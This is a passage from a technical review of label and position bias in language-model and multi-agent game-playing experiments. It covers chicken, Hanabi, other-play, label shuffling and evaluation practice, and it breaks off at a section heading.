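Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs were as follows.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

If player 2 swerves with probability r, going straight earns player 1 an average of 3r − 5(1 − r) = 8r − 5, and swerving earns 2r + (1 − r) = r + 1. Going straight is better only if 8r − 5 > r + 1, so r must be above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The game has two equilibria without random choices. In each, one player goes straight and the other swerves, and each player prefers the equilibrium in which it goes straight.

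The prompt contained a letter for each of the two actions, the payoffs and an instruction to answer with one letter. It did not mention cars. After every 20 rounds, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted each copy to make it more likely to choose letters whose payoffs had been higher than expected.

When S meant swerve and G meant go straight, every training run ended in one of the two equilibria. Garcia Segura and colleagues then gave player 1 a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. Finally, they kept the count and changed only player 2's letters, to N for swerving and M for going straight.

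| Player 1's extra information | Player 2's letters | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | S and G | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10 |
| Running count | S and G | 2.60 | 1.38 | 5 |
| Running count | N and M | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5 |

No single run ended near 2.60. Player 1 got its favourite equilibrium in four runs and the other one in the fifth. The extra information may not have been the reason, because the players had started unevenly. Early in training, player 1 went straight while player 2 swerved in 40 per cent of rounds. With player 2's new letters, the reverse happened in 46 per cent of early rounds, and all five runs ended with player 2 going straight.

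Each condition had only five runs. If the letters made no difference, the four runs that favoured player 1 would all fall in the same group of five about 5 per cent of the time. Early play shifted in the same direction as the later final outcomes, which makes the result more convincing.

The control shows that the extra information does not reliably help, but it may still have had an effect. With S and G, the players were copies of one model with the same letters, so the early imbalance may have come from the added text in player 1's prompt. Such text can change a model's starting probabilities whether or not the model uses it strategically. A run with N and M but no count would have shown the effect of the letters alone.

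### How a starting probability selects an equilibrium

With the letters N and M, player 2 swerved with probability 0.41 in the first round. Against that opponent, going straight earns player 1 an average of 8 × 0.41 − 5 = −1.72, while swerving earns 1.41, so training pushes player 1 towards swerving. Once player 1 swerves more than 6/7 of the time, player 2 earns more by going straight and learns to do so, which increases the advantage of swerving over going straight for player 1.

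If both players start out swerving less than 6/7 of the time, both at first learn to swerve more. Once one player passes 6/7, the other gets a higher expected payoff by going straight. The player whose action letters make it less likely to swerve at the start therefore has the advantage, even though the letters are unrelated to the payoffs and both players are the same model.

### A search over 325 pairs of letters

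Garcia Segura and colleagues also used letters deliberately, to create opponents with different starting behaviour. They took all 325 pairs of capital letters and measured the untrained model's probability of choosing each action in five situations: the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They selected the pairs for which the model's chance of choosing the first action was closest to 75, 50 or 25 per cent. The table shows the pairs they chose for chicken.

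| Letters for swerving and going straight | Chance of swerving in the first round | After both swerved | After both went straight | Average over the five situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and K | 61% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| N and M | 41% | 40% | 61% | 50% |
| T and F | 24% | 47% | 11% | 26% |

The first and last rows use the same letter for swerving. Changing the other letter from K to F cut the chance of swerving from 61 to 24 per cent in the first round, and from 82 to 11 per cent after a crash. The effect of a letter also depends on the game. With N and Y, the model chose the first action in the opening round 68 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 48 per cent in matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. None of the selected pairs appears with its letters swapped, so the figures can't distinguish a preference for a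 letter from a preference for an action.

The search was meant to test the paper's main method, ShapeLLM, which trains one player to influence how its opponent learns. The opponent still updates after every episode of 20 rounds, but the ShapeLLM player updates only after five episodes, so its reward includes the effects of its play on what the opponent learns in between.

ShapeLLM succeeded against all the selected opponents. In chicken, the trained player averaged between 2.95 and 3.00 points. It earned 2.99 against the opponent with N and M, while the player that only had a running count earned 1.00 against the same letters. ShapeLLM also came close to the maximum in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. But the researchers adjusted the training settings to the opponent. In chicken, for instance, they more than halved the learning rate for the opponent with T and F. The results show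 that the method can overcome different starting letters, but not that it can do so with the same training settings each time.

### When the model hardly tries the other action

Listing the actions in reverse order had a stronger effect than most of the letter changes. When the prompt put G before S, both players swerved in 99 per cent of rounds at the start of training. Both players also cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and chose heads in matching pennies almost every time. In all three games, the players favoured the action that was now listed last. Since the letters and payoffs differed between the games, position bias is the most likely cause.

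A strong bias toward one letter can prevent learning altogether. In chicken, if both players swerve in 99 per cent of rounds, each goes straight about once in 200 rounds. The algorithm cannot reinforce going straight when the model almost never does it, even though it would earn 3 points instead of 2. In some runs of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the players' choices did not change during training.

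Garcia Segura and colleagues solved most of this problem with a temporary bonus for choosing more randomly between the two letters. The player trained with ShapeLLM then averaged 3.99 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 2.77 in chicken. The chicken score was lower because in one of the five runs both players kept swerving.

These experiments used one small model that answered with a single token. Sobotka and colleagues found a weaker letter bias in the reasoning models they tested, so models that reason before answering may start with less bias and could then reach different equilibria. Results might also differ in games with more actions.

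### New names and swapped names

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They removed the game's name and replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with A and B so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about the game. Ordinary reinforcement learning still led the models to play greedily. Neutral letters alone do not ensure that a model learns a strategy, because as long as B always means defecting, the model can learn to output B without learning anything about the payoffs.

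Testing the trained model with different names can reveal this shortcut. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained models on the prisoner's dilemma with either selfish rewards or moral rewards based on utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges them by rules. The learned behaviour carried over when the researchers renamed the actions "action3" and "action4", names not used in training. But when they swapped the two training names, the selfish agent appeared moral.

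The two results are compatible. An agent trained to defect can learn both that a certain pattern of payoffs favours defecting and that a certain name earns points. New names remove the second cue and leave the first. When the names are swapped, the two cues favour different actions, and in this case the agent followed the name. A test with new names alone would have missed the problem. Such a test can also be too easy, because if the new names appear in the same order as the old ones, a rule such as "choose the second action" will still work.

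*MoralReason* (2025) criticises the study's evidence of transfer to other games on similar grounds. It argues that the test scenarios resemble the training scenarios too closely to prove that the models learned a general moral framework.

Separately trained agents may also coordinate because they share a preference for a label. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned models tended to settle on one equilibrium in games that required coordination, and players from separate training runs still achieved their objectives together. If the runs began with the same model and the same labels, the players may have inherited the same label preference. Relabelling the actions for one player would then make coordination fail.

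### Shuffling the labels during training

If the labels change from one training example to the next, choosing a particular label doesn't reliably earn points. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) used this approach with 49 models of at most three billion parameters each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of 15 games, with 20,000 examples per game. Every example labeled the actions with random capital letters in a random order and left out the game's name. The correct answer was a letter drawn according to the probabilities of a Nash equilibrium.

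The researchers then measured how closely each copy's probabilities matched the equilibrium in the other 14 games. Training transferred well in both directions between the prisoner's dilemma and two other games in which the selfish action is always better. It did not transfer meaningfully between these three games and Harmony, in which the cooperative action is always better. Learning to favor a fixed letter or position could not produce this pattern, so the models must have learned something from the payoffs.

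Chicken and the pure coordination game, a version of the button game, were among the best games to train on, perhaps partly because they weaken letter bias. Suppose an untrained model gives A a probability of 0.9 in a game where one action is always correct. Caiata and colleagues measure error as the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the equilibrium's. The error is 0.1² = 0.01 when the correct action is called A and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is called B, for an average of 0.41. A model that always answers 50–50 has a lower error, 0.25, even though it ignores the payoffs. The study compares training on different games, not training with shuffled labels against training with fixed ones, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from weaker letter bias.

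The drawback is that when a game has several equilibria, Caiata and colleagues train the model towards the one with random choices. In the pure coordination game, this means choosing each action half the time, so two perfectly trained models would match in only half of their games. With the chicken payoffs above, each player would swerve with probability 6/7, whatever the letters. Each would earn about 1.86 points on average, compared with an average of 2 across the players in either of the other equilibria, and they would crash in one round out of 49. But neither player would gain an advantage from its letters.

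### Rewarding the same choice in every order

Another approach rewards consistency directly. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, show a model the same question with its answers in several orders, using five orders for a question with four options and both orders for a comparison between two answers. The model samples several responses to each version. A response earns one reward for being correct and another for choosing the same content as responses to the other versions.

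The method also compares responses across all the orders, whereas ordinary training of this kind compares a response only with others to the same version. Ordinary training can therefore reinforce a model for doing well in an order that happens to suit it. In tests on seven benchmarks with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, the new method substantially reduced bias while maintaining overall performance.

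These questions have correct answers, but a tied game does not. Suppose that we applied the consistency reward to the button game, with the names A and B exchanged between the buttons. Since the prompt reads the same after the exchange, a model that outputs A with probability p chooses the same physical button only if it says A in one case and B in the other, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If consistency earns 1 and inconsistency costs 1, the average reward is

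2p(1 − p) − [1 − 2p(1 − p)] = 4p(1 − p) − 1.

This is −0.64 when p is 0.9 and peaks at zero when p is one half. The reward would therefore train the model to choose between the actions with equal probability, and two copies would no longer match more often than chance.

The loss of coordination would be smaller if the options had meaningful names. A model choosing among cities could earn the full consistency reward by always choosing Mannheim, wherever it appeared in the list. Two copies of the model could then still coordinate, even if they saw the cities in different orders.

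### Models that do not receive the order

Training reduces a bias but doesn't guarantee that it disappears. Changing a model's design can guarantee this for bias from the order of the options. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes the two parts of a language model that carry information about order. Ordinary models number the tokens in sequence and let each token use information only from those before it. Set-LLM starts numbering every option from the same point and stops information from passing between options. The model still reads the words within each option in order, but the order of the options cannot affect its answer.

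Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the usual design in 18 of 20 comparisons across five models and four sets of questions. On a set of science questions, a version of Gemma 2B with the usual design answered 56.3 per cent correctly on average across the different orders, but only 26.9 per cent correctly in every order. With the same additional training, the Set-LLM version scored 65.0 per cent on both measures.

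The model needs retraining to work with the new design, and Egressy and Stühmer had to run it at higher numerical precision, because small rounding errors could otherwise make the order matter again. Another option is to run an ordinary model on every possible order and take a majority vote, which takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five.

Retraining seems to be necessary for good results. An earlier method, set-based prompting, removes the order without further training, but Brown and McIlroy (2025) note in *Order Independence With Finetuning* that the unfamiliar input can make a model less accurate. They found that fine-tuning the model on such input significantly improved its accuracy and robustness to reordering.

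These designs remove position bias but not letter bias, so they would not remove the bias towards A that Sobotka and colleagues found. Egressy and Stühmer deleted the option numbers from one set of questions because the numbers would have revealed the order. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) also notes that numbering the options removes the guarantee of order-independence. Players in a game usually need a name for each action, and a model can prefer the name A even if it doesn't know which action came first.

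## Other-play and the case for training agents to ignore labels

The training methods in the last section make a model depend less on labels, but in a tied game they can also remove the only way for its copies to match. Some researchers still want agents to ignore labels. Their argument comes from game theory and concerns players who have no labels in common.

### Players without common names

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten set out to select a single equilibrium as the solution for each game. They required that the solution not depend on names, which in the button game leaves only the equilibrium in which both players toss coins.

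Even without common names for their actions, players can do better if they meet repeatedly. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players who want the same outcome but are unsure how a partner will choose among equally good options. In some of their examples, the players use a precedent as a focal point. They may choose an action with a lower payoff at first, hoping to create a useful precedent.

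Suppose that two players repeatedly face the same identical, unlabelled buttons, and each can see which button the other pressed. With two buttons, they press at random until they match, then keep pressing the button that worked. They miss once on average before the first match. With three buttons, they match in the first round only a third of the time, but if they miss, both can next press the one button that neither has tried. They therefore average only two thirds of a miss, even though three buttons are harder than two in a single round. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) develops this idea into a general method in which players make choices that keep reducing the game's symmetries as the history of play grows.

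Label invariance allows such rules, because "the button that worked" refers to what happened and not to a name. Ignoring names therefore hurts players mainly in short games. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, by Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, shows that requiring patient players to use symmetric strategies barely limits the payoffs they can reach.

### How other-play works

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues turned the requirement into a training method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In ordinary self-play, one algorithm trains two policies together. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after everything the agent has seen. The two policies can settle on any convention that earns a high reward, and another training run may settle on a different one. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that must avoid a collision. Some training runs would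 teach them to swerve left and others right, so robots from separate runs would crash half the time, although they could have slowed down instead.

Other-play trains each agent as if its partner's policy had passed through a random symmetry of the game. It looks for the joint policy

π* = argmax_π E_{φ∼Φ} [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

Here π¹ and π² are the two agents' policies, and π is the pair. J is the expected total reward when they play together. Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, and φ is a symmetry drawn uniformly from Φ. The policy φ(π²) is π² with its actions and observations relabeled by φ, so it treats action φ(a) as π² treats a. E is the average over draws of φ, and argmax gives the pair of policies with the highest average.

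The method needs only a small change to self-play training.

1. The developer lists the symmetries of the game.
2. Before each training game, a program draws one of them separately for each agent.
3. Each agent sees the game and chooses its actions under its own relabelling, and the program translates the actions back.
4. The learning algorithm then updates the agents in the usual way.

Other-play relabels actions independently for each agent during training, so an agent cannot increase its reward by relying on a label that its partner may use for a different action.

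Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, and they earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The symmetries are all the ways of rearranging the nine equal levers, so a symmetry can send any of them to any other, but the tenth lever never moves.

| What both agents do | Reward with the training partner | Average reward with a relabelled partner |
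|---|---|---|
| Pull one particular lever that pays 1 | 1 | 1/9, or about 0.11 |
| Choose at random among the nine | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Pull the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Mixing the last two approaches doesn't help. If each agent pulls the tenth lever with probability r and otherwise chooses at random among the nine, the average reward is 0.9r² + (1 − r)²/9, which is highest when r is 1. The tenth lever would still be the best choice if its reward were only 0.12. In 30 training runs, other-play agents learned to pull it, and they coordinated with agents from other runs. Self-play agents received a reward of 1 in training but failed with unfamiliar partners.

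Hu and colleagues argue that if one developer uses other-play, another can do no better than to use it too. But the tenth lever is a good choice only with a partner who reasons the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to suit a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the other nine levers, because self-play agents never pull the tenth. Other-play therefore still relies on a convention, but it is about how to train agents. Developers can agree on that in advance, which they can't do for the choice of lever in every game their agents may meet.

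### Early results in Hanabi

In 2020, Hu and colleagues also tested the method on two-player Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25. They treated the five card colours as interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings. They trained 12 agents with each training method, using four network designs.

| Training method | Score with the training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
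| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with a card-prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved scores with unfamiliar partners while barely lowering scores in training. The extra task of predicting whether a card was playable helped even more on its own, although it has nothing to do with relabelling. Besides treating some colours differently from others, self-play agents evidently had other habits that confused new partners.

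Training with relabelled colours also cannot remove private codes that work the same way for every colour. One other-play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which is as arbitrary as a code based on red.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. When Hu and colleagues compared games with the same deck, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 pairs and lower in three. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for ignoring labels in general, because casual Hanabi players probably have few conventions that depend on a particular colour. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), an agent trained purely by self-play coordinated with unfamiliar partners better than other-play agents did, so other-play is not the only way to get such results.

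### Several best policies that do not fit together

The proof by Hu and colleagues that other-play is the best possible method assumes that the objective has a single best solution. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it may have several, and that agents using different ones may fail to coordinate.

They first formalized the setting as the label-free coordination problem. Each developer receives the same game with its own random labels, trains a full set of agents, and keeps only one. These agents then play together in the original game. The problem is to find one learning algorithm that gives the highest average reward if every developer uses it.

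Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. The agents earn 1 for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. Without common labels they have to choose at random in the first round, which earns zero on average. If they miss, they choose at random again. If they match, they can both repeat their lever or both switch to the other one, and either rule ensures a second match. Each rule therefore earns

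0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

on average, which is the most that agents can earn here under other-play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always miss after a match, and their average is −0.5. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game, some runs learned to repeat and others to switch.

Both rules satisfy label invariance, so the players still face an arbitrary choice, now between rules for using the history instead of between lever names. *Breaking the Symmetry* describes the same difficulty in repeated games, where choosing among conventions is itself a coordination problem. It also finds that a slight conflict of interest between the players often leaves a single best convention.

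Treutlein and colleagues solved the formal problem by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains several policies, up to 32 in the experiments, and scores them with a neural network whose random weights are the same for all developers. Developers strip the labels from the record of play before scoring it, so the method works even if they named everything differently. Each developer then keeps the highest-scoring policy. With this rule, other-play is optimal in the label-free problem, and in the experiments it came close to the best possible reward.

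They nevertheless reject their own solution, because a shared set of random weights is the kind of arbitrary agreement the method was meant to avoid. Some tie-breaking rules are less arbitrary. For example, developers who all prefer simple policies might choose "repeat what worked". But in a second game, under every best other-play policy, one agent changed its lever after a mismatch while the other kept its own. Nothing obvious determines which agent should change, and it would be more sensible for both to choose at random. Choosing at random scores lower under the formal objective, so no tie-breaking rule would select it.

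Treutlein and colleagues propose that developers share only the general idea of an algorithm and write the code independently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in code matter. They wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the network design and learning rate schedule. With each version, they trained eight sets of agents on Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They kept the 11 versions that scored at least 5 in self-play. Agents from separate runs of one version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Such details therefore seem not to matter much, at least in Yokai. But one team made all the changes, and independent teams might disagree about larger questions, such as what the game's symmetries are.

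### Finding symmetries, or avoiding the need to

Other-play works only if the developer knows the game's symmetries. They are easy to see among ten levers, but Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding them in an arbitrary game is hard. Deciding whether a game has any symmetry, other than the trivial one that changes nothing, is as hard as deciding whether the points of a network can be rearranged without changing which ones are linked. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case, and the result holds even for two players with identical interests. The difficulty comes from having many actions. If the number of actions per player stays below a fixed limit, a program can find all the symmetries in time that grows only moderately with the size of the payoff table.

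The definition also requires payoffs to match exactly. If the three 12-point colours in the earlier game were instead worth 11.9, 12 and 12.1 points, they would no longer be symmetric, and other-play would choose the 12.1-point colour. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument that if both players are slightly unsure of the payoffs, they may still do better to choose red for 10 points, because each may misjudge which of the three colours is best.

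Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a way to train policies that respect a game's symmetries without listing those symmetries. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and many training algorithms include a small bonus for it. They prove that if the bonus is large enough, training ends at the same policy wherever it starts. Applying a symmetry of the game to a possible end point of training always gives a possible end point. Since there is only one, the symmetry must leave it unchanged, so the policy treats interchangeable actions alike.

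A large bonus also makes agents play too randomly, so after training they take the most probable action. The table shows average Hanabi scores with a bonus of 0.01 and with a larger bonus (0.08 for five players and 0.05 otherwise).

| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Larger bonus, self-play | Larger bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
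| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Changing one setting of a standard algorithm raised the two-player cross-play score above the previous best of 24.30, set by a method designed for unfamiliar partners.

The approach fails when the best symmetric policy requires near-certain play. Suppose stopping earns 1 point in Cat and Dog, and Bob always guesses after Alice removes the wall. If he is right with probability q and the penalty for removing the wall is 3 points, removing it earns 20q − 13 on average, which beats stopping when q is above 0.7. With a penalty of 8, q must be above 0.95, and a Bob trained with a large bonus for randomness is not reliable enough. Forkel and colleagues found that Alice learned to remove the wall when the penalty was 3. When it was 8, any bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary signals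 also led Alice to stop for 1 point, although removing the wall could have earned 2.

In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports a similar failure in a card game, where the gap remained even with a bonus of 100,000.

The proof also covers only an idealised form of training, with exact and continuous updates and a separate set of probabilities for every situation. Forkel and colleagues withdrew a stronger claim about noisy updates after finding a mistake in its proof, though they still expect it to be true. A language model uses the same weights for every situation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a large bonus would remove a preference for the letter A.

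### When players do share labels

Whether developers should train agents to ignore labels depends on how likely the players are to share them and on what else the payoffs offer. Suppose two agents play the lever game with the rule "pull the lowest-numbered lever that pays 1". Their numbers agree with probability c, and otherwise each has its own random numbering. They earn

c + (1 − c)/9

on average. This exceeds the safe 0.9 only if c is above 0.8875, so they should ignore the numbers unless they are about 89 per cent sure that they share them.

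If all ten levers have a payoff of 1, the same rule has an expected payoff of c + (1 − c)/10, compared with 1/10 for choosing at random. Relying on the numbers is therefore never worse than choosing at random, and it is better if there is even a small chance that the agents share them. The case for ignoring labels is strong when the payoffs single out a good alternative, but very weak when all the options are exactly tied.

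People can coordinate on focal points such as Saturday night, so an agent trained to ignore the names of cities or times of the week would be a poor partner for them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people coordinate through labels with a shared meaning, and they restrict their argument to agents without such labels.

The other-play objective can accommodate shared labels, because the developer decides which relabellings go into Φ. If both players see the same action names and know it, the developer can leave out relabellings that rename the actions for only one player. With only the identity left in Φ, other-play becomes ordinary self-play. This allows a convention based on names but doesn't determine which one the agents learn, so separate training runs could still settle on different levers. The agents would also need a common rule, such as taking the first option, and language models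 often have one already. For example, alphabetical order helped code agents earn more than the safe payoff in the tied version of Tiny Hanabi.

A blanket requirement to ignore labels would also make it harder for agents to take different roles. Treutlein and colleagues extend other-play to symmetries that exchange the players, which would discourage a rule such as "player 1 goes first". The written instructions against arbitrary conventions had a similar effect on language models, which were left waiting at the bridge. A narrower requirement would be to ignore only labels that may differ between the players. To meet it, an agent needs to know which labels its partner sees, and the prompts in most of the experiments on language models don't include this information.

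### Safe Pareto improvements

Label invariance has a different use in bargaining, where it can support agreements between players who expect different outcomes. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who each send a representative to play for them. They ask whether the players can change the representatives' instructions in a way that is sure to leave nobody worse off, without predicting how the representatives will play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, after the standard term for a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

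One way to achieve this is to replace the game with one that has the same structure but better payoffs. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on chicken. Player 2 has a third action, conceding, which gives 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so neither player expects a concession. Before playing, both commit to a token game in which they only announce "dare" or "swerve". They then carry out the actions they have agreed on for that pair of announcements.

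| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if player 1 announces "dare" and player 2 announces "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 points. If both announce "dare", they draw lots, then both actually dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each. Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the strategic problem is unchanged. Each player can therefore accept the token game even if both expect to win the original one.

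*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) explicitly assumes that players make corresponding choices in games with the same structure, and the guarantee depends on this assumption. Agents that respond to labels can violate it. Suppose two such agents would have reached the second row in the original game, but the new names lead both to dare in the token game. Player 1 then gets −2 instead of 5 and player 2 gets −2 instead of 1, although every row of the token game is at least as good for both players as the same row of the original.

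Averages can fall too. In the chicken experiments with Gemma 2 2B, changing one letter cut the untrained model's chance of swerving in the first round from 61 to 24 per cent. Suppose two such copies play the original game with the first pair of letters and the token game with the second. Each copy's average would fall from 1.17 points in the original game to 0.53 in the token game. If the copies had kept swerving 61 per cent of the time, the average would have risen to 3.09.

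Some safe improvements don't need the assumption, because every outcome of the new game is at least as good for both players as every outcome of the old one. That is impossible here because each player would have to receive at least 5 points, and no outcome of the original game gives the two of them more than 8 in total.

The agents don't have to ignore labels altogether. If the token game uses the same action names in the same order as the original, a preference for one name should affect both games similarly. But the payoffs still differ, and that alone can change how a model plays. Llama-3-8B, for example, cooperated far more often in the disguised prisoner's dilemma after a similar change to the payoffs. Even agents that pass both tests may reach different outcomes in the two games if they choose at random. Their average payoffs would still improve, but a particular game could end worse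 for both players than the one it replaced.

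## Relabelling as a requirement for evaluations

Anyone who wants agents to ignore labels, or to use them well, first has to measure how much the agents rely on them. Some researchers rename and reorder the actions throughout an experiment, while others keep the same two letters. A rule for evaluations could make relabelling standard, but it would have to specify which labels to change, how to report the results and whether a model that depends on labels should fail.

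### How recent experiments handle labels

Affonso had 25 models play 38 games. For each trial, he drew one of six pairs of neutral letters, such as J and F or Q and X, following earlier work on repeated games by Akata and colleagues. He also shuffled the order of the options in every round, so that over many trials a preference for one position would not consistently favour one action. Preventing the same problem with letters also requires swapping the two letters within each pair. If J always meant "cooperate" when the pair was J and F, a preference for J over F would look like cooperation. The nine frontier models played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so each of those results depends on a single letter pair.

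In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before every move. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. The actions were always called A and B, A always came first, and the payoffs always appeared in the same order. In an appendix, Lorè and colleagues leave open whether their results are robust to changes in these labels and orderings.

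A simple preference for A can't explain why agents switched actions when they played without messages, because 91.5 per cent of the Qwen agents changed their action after every round. A tendency to avoid repeating the last letter could explain it, as Lorè and colleagues acknowledge. With messages, agents chose A 82 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the game, compared with 59 to 71 per cent without them. In all four games, both players earn more if they both choose A than if they both choose B, so the messages may have helped agents find the better outcome, or may have strengthened a preference for the first letter. If the experimenters swapped the letters and the agents then settled on B, the first explanation would be more likely.

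*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes seven recommendations, such as using the default temperature, avoiding personas and reporting how many answers were invalid, but none is to swap labels or reorder options. The closest is to let models answer freely instead of choosing from a list. In tests of four models on five decisions, replacing a free numerical answer with 21 listed options significantly changed the results in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. Free answers suit questions such as how much money to give away, but in the button game the player has to choose between actions that already have names.

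### What an average can hide

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a more complete design. Six models played versions of matching pennies, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Foster used three letter pairs, assigned the letters to the actions in both possible ways and listed the actions in both orders, which gave 12 versions of each prompt.

In the symmetric version of the game, each player should choose both actions equally often. When models reasoned before answering in the role of the player who wants to match, they chose each action about half the time on average across the 12 prompts, as random play would. But Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in all 1,440 of its replies, and each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. An opponent who could see the list could have predicted almost every move.

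When Foster made one of this player's prizes four times as large, the models chose the action with that prize at least 95 per cent of the time. Order mainly affected the reasoning models when the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, as in the button game. These models date from 2026, so position bias in ties also occurs in newer models.

Testing position alone would not have been enough either. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning, it chose the first-listed action 49.9 per cent of the time, but it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was called Z than when it was called W.

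The effect on coordination can be calculated. Suppose that two copies of a model play the button game, that both see the same version of the prompt, and that each presses the left button with a probability p that depends on the version. If p̄ is the average of p over all versions, the average matching rate is

p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p, its average squared distance from p̄. Anyone who knows only the average can calculate the first two terms, but not the third. A model that tosses a fair coin has p = 0.5 in every version, so the variance is zero and two copies match half the time. A model that always takes the first option has p = 1 in half the versions and p = 0 in the rest. Its average is also 0.5, but the variance is 0.25 and two copies match every time.

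Averaging over labels is still useful when the aim is to measure something else. In Wang's experiment, model copies had to choose different roles from their neighbours. Wang assigned the letters to the roles at random in every query so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. Giving the six possible assignments equal weight changed the main results by at most 0.1 percentage points. This confirms that the random draws were well balanced, but it does not rule out an effect of the letters on individual choices.

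### First place in a shop

Balancing the order can also hide large differences in what an agent will pay. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested AI shoppers on pairs of products with the same features and ratings. The researchers usually added a sales message to one product, then raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point measures the message's influence. Each product appeared first half the time.

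When two products had the same price and neither had a sales message, every model chose the first one almost every time. GPT-4o's bias looks milder across all 14,976 of its trials, where it chose the first product 56.3 per cent of the time. But one product cost more than the other in seven out of eight of these trials, and a sales message often gave the model another reason to choose. In conditions where the message had little influence, the share rose to about 65 per cent.

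Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product in about 97 per cent of trials. Because the order was balanced across trials, it chose each product about half the time, as it would have by choosing at random. Buecheler and colleagues warn that an even split in balanced trials is not evidence of indifference, and they exclude this model from their comparisons.

A message's influence on GPT-4o also depended on where its product appeared. The table shows how much more the product could cost before the model chose it only half the time.

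| Message | Product shown first | Product shown second | Both orders combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 7.1% | 0% or less | 1.3% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 6.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 16.2% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 25.7% | 13.1% | 19.8% |

The combined figure for the first message describes neither position well. The combined figures are also not averages of the figures for the two positions, because Buecheler and colleagues first average the choices at each price and then find the price at which the share falls to half.

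### A score for robustness

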